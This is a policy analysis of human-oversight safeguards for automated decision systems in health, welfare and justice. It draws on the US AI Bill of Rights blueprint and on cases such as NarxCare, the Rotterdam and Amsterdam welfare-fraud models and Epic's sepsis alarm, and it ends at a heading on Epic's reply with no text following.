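# Extra human oversight for automated systems in health, justice, work, education and welfare

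## Four extra safeguards for sensitive uses

Public agencies, hospitals, employers and insurers use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a treatment, a job or a prison sentence. Such software is usually called an automated system, a term that covers anything from a simple points score to a large language model, as long as its output makes or shapes a decision about a person. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the US president, set out five principles for these systems in its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. People should get systems that work and do not discriminate, keep some control over their data, know when a system plays a part in a decision about them, and be able to reach a human when something goes wrong. The office asked for four more safeguards in health, employment, education, criminal justice and other "sensitive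 domains".

The White House also listed harms that had already happened. In one, a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and she could not get pain medication. She tracked down the cause, but doctors were afraid to override the system, so she went without.

The story comes from WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021), which gives a less clear-cut account. Kathryn, a 32-year-old student in Michigan with endometriosis, had been in hospital for four days when a staff member pointed to high scores in her chart and told her she would get no more opioids. The hospital sent her home still in pain. Two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a report from NarxCare. NarxCare, a product of the company Appriss, uses state registries of prescriptions for controlled drugs to give doctors a set of risk scores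 for each patient. Vets had prescribed opioids, sedatives and barbiturates for Kathryn's two dogs, and a pet's prescriptions are registered under the owner's name. Kathryn inferred that these prescriptions explained her scores. This is plausible, but she also took a sedative herself, which is a known risk factor in combination with opioids, and Appriss told WIRED that pets very rarely raise a score. Nobody outside Appriss could determine the cause, because only the company knew exactly how it calculated the most complex of its scores.

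The White House defined a sensitive domain as an area where activities can cause material harm, including serious harm to people's rights. It named health, family planning and care, employment, education, criminal justice and personal finance, and expected the list to change as social norms do. It left "high-risk decision" undefined. The sensible reading is a decision in one of these areas that can deprive someone of liberty, health, income or another important right. Cutting off a hospital patient's pain relief would qualify.

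### What each safeguard should prevent

The first safeguard is narrow scoping. A system in a sensitive domain should have "a defined goal", and human overseers should be able to justify each item of data by that goal. The White House warned in particular against data about a person's community, social network or group, because using these can lead to indirect discrimination. Narrow scoping addresses a common administrative failure, in which data influence an unrelated decision just because they are available. For example, a dog's barbiturate prescription has no bearing on whether its owner misuses opioids. Some states now require NarxCare to mark veterinary prescriptions with a paw print, but according to WIRED those prescriptions can apparently still influence the owner's scores. Doctors must then correct for irrelevant data that narrow scoping would have excluded.

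The next safeguard is local validation, which means testing a system in the place where it will be used. Tests should show that the system is safe and effective "for that specific situation", and nobody should assume that a good result in one location or for one purpose carries over to another. A system that does well on its developer's records can do badly with other patients or with staff who work differently. The office's example was a sepsis alarm that hundreds of hospitals had installed.

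Testing can also expose problems unrelated to place. Angela Kilby, an economist at Northeastern University, used the insurance records of about 7 million people to build a model similar to the one Appriss had described for its overdose score. Even when she flagged only patients at or above the 99th percentile of risk, just 11% had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. Addiction is rare in the general population, so even a low rate of false alarms among healthy people produces more false alarms than true cases. Kilby's data differed from Appriss's, so her 11% doesn't measure NarxCare's accuracy, but it shows why a purchaser should want to see that measured.

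Human consideration is the safeguard most people think of first. The White House says automated systems "should not be allowed to directly intervene in high-risk situations" without it. It guards against cases that no designer foresaw, and against errors that would otherwise affect someone's life with nobody in a position to notice.

The last safeguard concerns access to confidential material. Companies often treat source code and scoring formulas as trade secrets, so a person who suspects an error can't show it. The office wanted designers, developers and users of these systems to "consider limited waivers of confidentiality", which would let named examiners see protected material while keeping it from everyone else. This material would include source code, documentation and data during legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to hand over evidence. The office also asked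 for models simple enough for such examiners to understand.

NarxCare shows what happens without this safeguard. Two years after Kathryn's story appeared, Marketplace's *Artificial intelligence may influence whether you can get pain medication* (2023) reported that Bamboo Health, by then the company behind NarxCare, would not share the formula for its overdose score or address questions about the score's accuracy. The company said it kept reviewing and validating the algorithm. A peer-reviewed study had by then found NarxCare's simpler scores potentially useful as a first screen, but the public had only the company's assurances about the more complex overdose score.

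### Good news by machine, bad news by a person

The rule on human consideration deliberately lets a system give people information or some other positive outcome by itself, but not intervene by itself in a high-risk situation. The office's two examples of such situations are sentencing and medical care. Software could therefore approve a treatment at once, while a refusal that endangers the patient's health would have to wait for a person. The reason for the difference is presumably that a mistaken approval usually costs an institution some money, while a mistaken refusal harms an individual who may be ill, poor or detained, and unable to contest it.

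The split is imperfect, though, because where money or places are limited, automatically approving one applicant means refusing another. The White House was also inconsistent about which decisions the duty covers. Its short statement of the principle covers "adverse or high-risk decisions", which would include any decision against the person concerned, but the detailed version covers only high-risk ones.

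The office also did not define human consideration. For the phrase to mean anything, a person must weigh the case before the decision takes effect, with the time, information and authority to override the system, which means departing from its recommendation. If nobody can realistically do that, the person's review cannot change the decision.

### Three places to put the person

Rules that call for "human involvement" can refer to quite different arrangements.

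In one, a person decides and the machine advises, as in Kathryn's case. Appriss insists that only a doctor, not a NarxCare score, can determine treatment, so on paper she had human consideration all along. But doctors had good reason not to use their authority to depart from the score. Most states require prescribers to consult the registries or risk losing their licence, and the authorities can prosecute doctors who prescribe to patients with high-risk scores. "I think prescribers have gotten really scared," Sarah Wakeman, an addiction specialist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told WIRED.

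In another arrangement, the system makes a decision and a person approves it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, this power had little effect because advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many passed them on without checking them properly because their targets rewarded volume.

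Under the remaining arrangement, a person reviews a case only after somebody complains. The Blueprint requires at least this for every automated system that can affect people's rights, but in sensitive domains it also requires a person to be involved beforehand. Michigan's experience shows why the timing matters. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, which is also on the White House's list of harms, to find fraud in benefit claims. Under new leadership, the agency reviewed the files and published the results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Appeals had settled 4,955 cases, and in 62,784 others the accused had paid or owed a penalty and never appealed, so the appeals process had reached about one in fourteen of these cases.

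| Cases without an appeal | Number | Fraud findings that the agency reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Human involvement may explain part of the gap between the two rows, but the computer chose which cases to refer, so the two groups probably differed from the start. The investigators were also still wrong 44% of the time. The agency added that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud. STPP (2024), the University of Michigan's science and technology policy programme, reports that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people and that a $20 million settlement took nearly nine years. It also repeats an error rate of 93%, which is higher than either figure in the agency's full review.

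### Automation bias

Having a person review a decision before it takes effect helps only if that person can tell when the machine is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, gives the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use the machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to omission errors, where someone misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, where someone acts on the system's wrong advice.

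*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment with software that warns of prescribing mistakes, found both. Correct warnings cut errors by 58.8% compared with no software. When the software was wrong, errors rose by 86.6%. Participants also missed 28.7% more mistakes when the software stayed silent than when they worked without it. If we ignore how serious each mistake was, these figures roughly imply that the software would do more good than harm until it was wrong in about 40% of cases. A safeguard of human consideration relies on people to catch the machine's mistakes, and automation bias is an argument against that reliance rather than against machine advice itself.

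Expertise is not much protection against an AI system's mistakes. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A busy official faces much the same situation if agreeing with a system takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification.

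A year before the Blueprint came out, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Twenty restricted decisions made by machine alone, a restriction an agency can get around by adding a person to rubber-stamp them. Fourteen stressed human discretion. Only seven required the human contribution to be "meaningful", and none of those defined the word precisely. Green argued that people are bad at judging when an algorithm has gone wrong, so these policies give false comfort and shift the blame onto junior staff. He acknowledged contrary evidence that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. He proposed that agencies should have to show, before adopting a system, that it belongs in the decision at all and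 that the planned human oversight works.

The White House's Blueprint partly addresses his concern. It asks for regular training against automation bias and continuing checks that the people involved do not make the results worse, but it sets no standard for passing those checks. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is more concrete. It recommends capping each reviewer's workload, recording and analysing every override, occasionally testing how staff decide without the machine, and having more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects. The EDPS also warns that a system in which people must often intervene should not be used until it is fixed.

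### A document without force

The Blueprint's legal disclaimer describes it as "non-binding" and adds that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". The text is now in the Biden White House archive, under a banner that labels it historical material "frozen in time".

Some of its wording is also soft. Companies need only "consider" waivers of confidentiality, and only "where necessary". The disclaimer leaves all lawful activities of government agencies unrestricted, explicitly including law enforcement, national security and intelligence. This fits poorly with the inclusion of criminal justice among the sensitive domains.

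Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* called the exemption for law enforcement perhaps the greatest limitation of all, given the record of false arrests after facial recognition. It also criticized the lack of anyone responsible for enforcing the rest of the blueprint. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on the text at the White House, had already answered the complaint about enforcement in an interview with Hendrix (2022), *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. He pointed out that his office could not make laws or regulations, and called the blueprint "a start."

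That reply is fair on enforcement, but it doesn't address the exemption, which the office could have written differently. However, Venkatasubramanian also told Hendrix that the drafters had taken time to make everyone in government comfortable with the text. On law enforcement, he conceded that the concerns were well known and that there was "very little governance". The EU's AI Act and a US memo on federal agencies' use of high-impact AI later set binding rules with some of the same content.

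Whether or not the safeguards are legally binding, anyone can use them to question an automated system in a sensitive domain. What was its goal, and did all of its data serve that goal? Where was it tested, and on whom? Who could reject a decision before it took effect, and what consequences would they have faced for doing so? Who, apart from the company that built the system, could inspect it?

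## Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam: limiting the goal and the data

Rotterdam and Amsterdam both built software to pick out people whose welfare benefits or applications the city should check. Rotterdam gave its model hundreds of facts about each person. Amsterdam, which started a few years later, settled on 15 and used a model that people could read. Comparing the two gives a rough test of narrow scoping, the White House's limit on a system's goal and data. The test is only rough because Rotterdam scored people already on welfare, while Amsterdam scored new applicants. But both cities let outsiders examine their models, which few public bodies do.

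### Rotterdam scored everyone on welfare

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, using a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent almost two years obtaining the model, its code and its training data, which the city released by accident. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues counted 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, marital status, about 20 variables on language, and caseworkers' opinions. In *Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, a law-journal comparison of the two cities' models, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) report more than 60 characteristics. The counts are probably compatible, because Rotterdam often spread one characteristic, such as knowledge of Dutch, over many variables.

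The goal was also broad. According to the City of Rotterdam's own project report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the team set out to predict whether someone was receiving more benefit than they were entitled to. It decided against predicting deliberate fraud because it could not always determine intent from the records. The team counted a past investigation as a hit if the city had reclaimed money, or had ended or adjusted the benefit, so an honest mistake on a form counted the same as a concealed job.

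The model consisted of 500 small decision trees. Each tree sorted people using up to nine questions, such as whether they were female, and each new tree corrected for the mistakes of the earlier ones. The software combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. Officials referred people from the top tenth of the ranking for investigation, about 1,000 on average.

The city and the journalists describe the next step differently. In a letter to the city council, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), the city called it a periodic interview to check that the benefit still fitted the person's situation. It said this was not a fraud investigation, and that the interviewer followed the same procedure however the person had been selected. Braun and colleagues report that some referrals led to a check of bank statements and others to home visits, in which investigators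 reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors had led to cuts, demands for repayment and the loss of the whole benefit.

In the city's own trials, a model with about 50 inputs classified 63% of test cases correctly, compared with about half for guessing. With about 400 inputs, accuracy rose to 68%. It stayed at 68% when the team added counts of some 1,400 words from caseworkers' notes. The team still rated the potential for improvement as very high.

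In a 2017 pilot, the model did modestly better than random selection. The city re-examined 151 people with high scores, and about 40% lost their benefit or had to repay money, compared with 30% of a randomly chosen control group. The city ended the benefits of 22% of the high scorers and 9% of the control group. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is harsher than the pilot supports, but for about 60% of the high scorers, the re-examination found no reason to stop benefits or reclaim money.

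Some of the inputs had no defensible link to the goal. WIRED and Lighthouse Reports describe a caseworker's note that a woman's "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle" were unsuitable for a job application, and such remarks influenced the score. Some recipients had the code 0 in the language field. The city admitted it did not understand this code, yet people with it were overrepresented in the high-risk group. Age affected the score more than any other input, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880.

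### How an ordinary fact can stand in for origin or sex

Rotterdam's model did not use race, ethnicity or place of birth. Braun and colleagues tested whether other inputs had the same effect by changing people's characteristics in two copies of the data and scoring both. When they recorded everyone as speaking poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when they recorded everyone as speaking good Dutch. When they recorded everyone as a migrant mother, it flagged more than five times as many as when they recorded everyone as a single Dutch man. The journalists could show that the model flagged far more people in these groups, but not whether it was wrong about them more often, because they did not have the results of the investigations.

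A proxy is an input that stands in for another characteristic. Suppose an applicant, Samira, moved to the Netherlands six years ago and has rented five different rooms since. A model that does not use her nationality gives her a score of 0.50, then adds 0.08 because she has had more than three addresses, which puts her over a threshold of 0.56. Another applicant, Jan, has the same income and savings but has lived in one flat for ten years, so his score stays at 0.50. If 40% of migrant applicants and 15% of other applicants have had more than three addresses, the model will flag migrants far more often even though it does not use their origin. Sex can affect scores in the same way, for instance through earlier benefit claims, if more women than men in the city have claimed after a divorce.

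Addresses are relevant to welfare because recipients must report changes in their living situation. An official could therefore argue that the system's goal justifies using the number of addresses, so deleting that input isn't an obvious answer. Meuwese and colleagues point out that every characteristic correlates to some degree with a protected one such as ethnicity or sex, so proxies can't be cleanly separated from other data. Some proxies are also hard to foresee. In Rotterdam, people with poor Dutch were less likely to have a caseworker's comment in fields such as "attitude", and a missing comment slightly raised the score for one migrant profile.

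The city's auditors gave a similar warning in 2021. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* named low literacy as a possible proxy and found that citizens could not properly see how the algorithm contributed to their being called for re-examination. By then, Rotterdam had changed which inputs the model used four times. The city also had code to check whether the model picked some groups too often, but confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used this code. The city says that similar internal assessments found bias it could not remove, and it stopped using the model that year.

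### Amsterdam chooses 15 inputs

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. The city meant it to replace the caseworker who first decides which new applications go to investigators, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city's goal, more specific than Rotterdam's, was to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It had reason to, since more than half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

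*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, confirms that the model used 15 data points. They covered the applicant's address and housing, earlier benefits, assets and income. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid likely proxies such as postcodes.

Amsterdam chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine. It calculates a separate score for each input and adds the scores up, so anyone with access can see how much an input such as the number of addresses contributed to the total. This is an improvement on Rotterdam's model, whose 500 trees combined all the inputs at once. But Meuwese and colleagues note that how the model arrives at each score remains opaque, and that a city could explain it to an applicant only in statistical terms.

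Amsterdam trained its model on 3,400 earlier investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Limiting the model's inputs fixed neither problem, because both were in the labels it learned from.

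An application that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement officer, who checked whether it needed investigating. If it did, a second officer investigated and could demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home. A third employee made the final decision. The city also planned training and written instructions to counter automation bias. This human review was fairly thorough, but most of it came after the investigation had started, and an investigation can delay money that an applicant badly needs.

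### Four ways to count wrongful suspicion

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

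These figures depend on how one counts. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the city's original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

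Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on every measure except the last, the share of flags that are wrong, which is higher for Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who are wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally.

The measures conflict because the two groups had the label "investigation-worthy" at different rates. The table implies that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data had it, and about 60% of the others. While that difference exists, no model that wrongly flags anyone can be equal on all four measures. If a model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would be fair by the measure the city chose, but an applicant with nothing to investigate would have about a 26% risk of being flagged if Dutch and about 35% if not. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from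 the applicants and how much from the habits of earlier investigators.

The city also ran the test on its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the past

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. It gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more among cases labelled worth investigating, and did the opposite among cases with nothing to investigate. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data, so the proxies for nationality lost much of their predictive value.

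This worked on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap on the table's last measure grew. Parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting for nationality widened that gap too. A spokesperson for Amsterdam confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

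Amsterdam could find the bias against migrants, and correct it by reweighting, only because it could look up the nationality of past applicants. If a city takes "only the data it needs" to mean deleting nationality from its records, the model may still use proxies for nationality, and nobody will be able to measure the result. A better rule is to keep protected characteristics out of the score but make them available, under strict controls, to the people who test it. The EU's AI Act has a provision on this use of sensitive data.

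### Advice that the city took and advice that it did not

Amsterdam's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom who was advising the city informally, did not. He warned that reweighting for one characteristic would not correct for combinations of characteristics, so the model could still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes. The finding about parents suggests that he was right to worry about groups the test did not cover.

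In late 2021 the team presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and their representatives. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's account of its research projects, the council objected that using year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. In response, the team reduced the number of inputs and dropped age.

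But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", and that the method was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists there was "too much emotion in that group" for it ever to have agreed. This seems unfair, since the team had acted on the council's specific criticisms. Elected members of the city council learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start.

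### The live pilot

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in the spring and summer of 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations, and that these were hardly more likely to find something than investigations of applicants chosen by caseworkers. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

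The city's account is more favourable. It reports on openresearch.amsterdam, without figures, that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is more credible because it draws on the pilot's counts of right and wrong flags in eight demographic categories, although the city supplied those counts and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. In both accounts, the comparison with caseworkers is weaker than it appears. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so nobody could compare the bias of the two methods on the same applications.

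The evidence for the new bias may also be inconclusive. If the model wrongly flagged 200 people, drawn from equal numbers of men and women, a gap of 22% would mean about 110 women and 90 men, a difference that chance alone could produce. A longer pilot might have settled the question, and de Koning's team wanted about 12 more months.

The excess of investigations is easier to explain. More than half of the cases in the model's training data were worth investigating, but such cases are much rarer among the ordinary applicants it then scored. The threshold of 0.56 was too low for these applicants, and the city could have raised it. The city discovered this only by testing the model where it would be used, which is the subject of the next section. The low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction, and neither the city nor the journalists have a full explanation for that.

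In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The council accepted his decision the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

### What the smaller set of inputs achieved

Limiting the data removed the arbitrary inputs. No applicant in Amsterdam could come under suspicion because of a remark about her make-up or a language code that nobody understood. It also let people criticise the model before it affected anyone, because a committee of welfare recipients can discuss 15 inputs in an evening and object to year of birth. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the same kind of scrutiny could have revealed the bias in Rotterdam's categories before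 the city used the model. That is plausible for inputs such as language, but less so for a missing comment in a caseworker's file.

Critics of narrow scoping usually argue that it discards useful information. Rotterdam's trials offer some support for this, since going from 50 to 400 inputs raised accuracy by five percentage points. But adding another 1,400 inputs brought no improvement, which suggests that the gains run out. A city that wants extra data should have to show a similar gain and argue that it is worth the intrusion.

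Using fewer inputs did not make the selection fair or useful. Amsterdam's model still had proxies and still learned from old investigations, and according to the better evidence, it chose no better than the caseworkers. Because this safeguard only limits what may go into a system, somebody still has to measure the results.

### Was the goal itself wrong?

De Zwart thinks no choice of inputs could have fixed Smart Check. He told the journalists that the city had used every tool in the "responsible-AI tool kit" on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", namely using data on past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. He would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, and other advocates said the city should have dealt with the rising cost of living and the burden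 on recipients of documenting every change in their circumstances. Such opposition may be common among people on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which even the promise of a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, replies that stopping the model was also a choice. The city went back to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by the time of the 2025 article. Van der Vliet doesn't dispute the point, and said her group had always called the existing system discriminatory.

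Berkers and Chen are right that human selection isn't neutral. That is a reason to fix how caseworkers select people, but it supports replacing them with a model only if the model does better, which Smart Check did not clearly do. A third method, which Rotterdam used alongside its model, is to choose people at random. This involves no proxies and needs no personal data beyond a list of names. The 2017 pilot suggests that for every 1,000 re-examinations, the model would have led to about 400 stopped benefits or repayments, and a random draw to about 300. A city could reasonably decide that the extra 100 don't justify scoring 30,000 people. The case for a random draw is weaker for new applications, because a caseworker can see when a form contradicts itself.

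### Dutch practice since the pilots

Neither city has brought its model back. Rotterdam lists its model as out of use in the Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, and by 2023 it had paused work on a successor. In March 2025 Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser in Amsterdam, said of using AI to evaluate applicants, "We're not going to do that anymore."

However, the Netherlands has not given up risk profiling in general. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit with which Meuwese, Parie and Voogt are involved, convened a committee on the Rotterdam case. The committee concluded that cities may use algorithms to select people for re-examination under strict conditions, but it judged Rotterdam's type of model unsuitable because nobody could explain it well enough. It drew up a list of acceptable and unacceptable inputs, which other cities could copy to keep their own models narrowly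 scoped. It also advised cities to combine algorithms with manual profiles and random samples.

The law is less settled. In April 2025 a member of parliament asked the government about a report that public bodies may profile people for risk without specific legislation, and ministers replied that July, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025). Cities meanwhile rely largely on their own rules. Rotterdam's auditors were much milder in a second study than in 2021, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. Rekenkamer Utrecht, that city's audit office, was less reassured. Its *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (December 2025) found that staff did not always follow the city's rules on algorithms, so it was not always clear whether the city was doing enough to reduce the risks.

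## A hospital sepsis alarm: testing a system where it will be used

Amsterdam discovered that its threshold was too low only when it ran Smart Check on real applicants. Hundreds of American hospitals took a larger risk by installing a computer alarm for sepsis before anyone outside the company that made it had tested it thoroughly. The White House later used this alarm to illustrate the need for local validation.

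Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which the patient's organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to official figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Patients need antibiotics and fluids quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. But sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops, and doctors are often sure of it only afterwards. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, so managers as well as doctors want an early warning.

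Epic Systems, whose health-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, offered a sepsis alarm as part of that software. It built the first Epic Sepsis Model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model multiplies each relevant item in a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The items include treatments, such as antibiotics, as well as signs of illness. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes, and staff get an alert when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6.

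### The test at Michigan

Karandeep Singh, a Michigan professor, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the health system. He noticed that the health system had a licence for Epic's model but no independent evidence that it worked. In 2021 Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

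The curve shows how the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of other patients wrongly flagged both rise as the threshold falls. The area under it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Perfect ranking gives an area of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The area is not the share of sepsis cases that the model finds, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, treats an area of 0.87 from a later study as if it meant 87% of cases.

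Measuring the share of cases found requires a threshold and two more measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alarm flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, which reviews the evidence on sepsis alarms, gives Michigan's sensitivity as 33% and its specificity as 83%.

In 1,000 hospital stays, at a rate of 7%, about 70 patients develop sepsis and 930 do not. The alarm catches 33% of the 70, which is 23 patients, and misses 47. It also wrongly flags 17% of the 930, which is 158 patients. Staff therefore get alerts for 181 patients, about one in eight of whom has sepsis.

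The alarm performs better than chance, flagging patients with sepsis about twice as often as other patients. But there are 13 other patients for every one with sepsis, so false alarms outnumber true ones, as they did in Kilby's model of overdose risk. A far better alarm, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would still be wrong about more than six in ten of the patients it flagged.

The alarm seldom found patients whom doctors had overlooked. If it had done so more often, and if checking a patient took a minute, one correct alert in eight might be acceptable for a disease this deadly. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the alarm flagged 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. For every 1,000 hospital stays, 181 patients had alerts, and about five of them were in this group. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*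 reports that 60% of the patients whom the alarm missed got timely antibiotics. These figures imply that a little under 900 patients with sepsis went without timely antibiotics, and that the alarm flagged only about a fifth of them.

### Why the score did worse in Michigan

Part of the gap comes from how Epic defined sepsis. The company used billing codes, which hospitals assign differently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used clinical criteria close to those of the federal health agencies. An alarm is most useful for cases clinicians have not recognised, but Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis, while not wrong, predicted sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

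The model's inputs made this worse, because some of them recorded what clinicians already suspected. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.87 when every score up to discharge was counted, but 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when the study also excluded scores calculated after a clinician had first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which are all signs that somebody suspects sepsis.

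Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the inputs. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Most correct alerts therefore went to staff who were already treating the patient.

Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Records contain less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. For comparison, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its area also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The area for Epic's model fell by 0.15, so more than half of that decline may have come from having less data.

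Patients also differ from one hospital to another. Researchers from three universities compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick people can look septic when they are not.

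### Epic's reply

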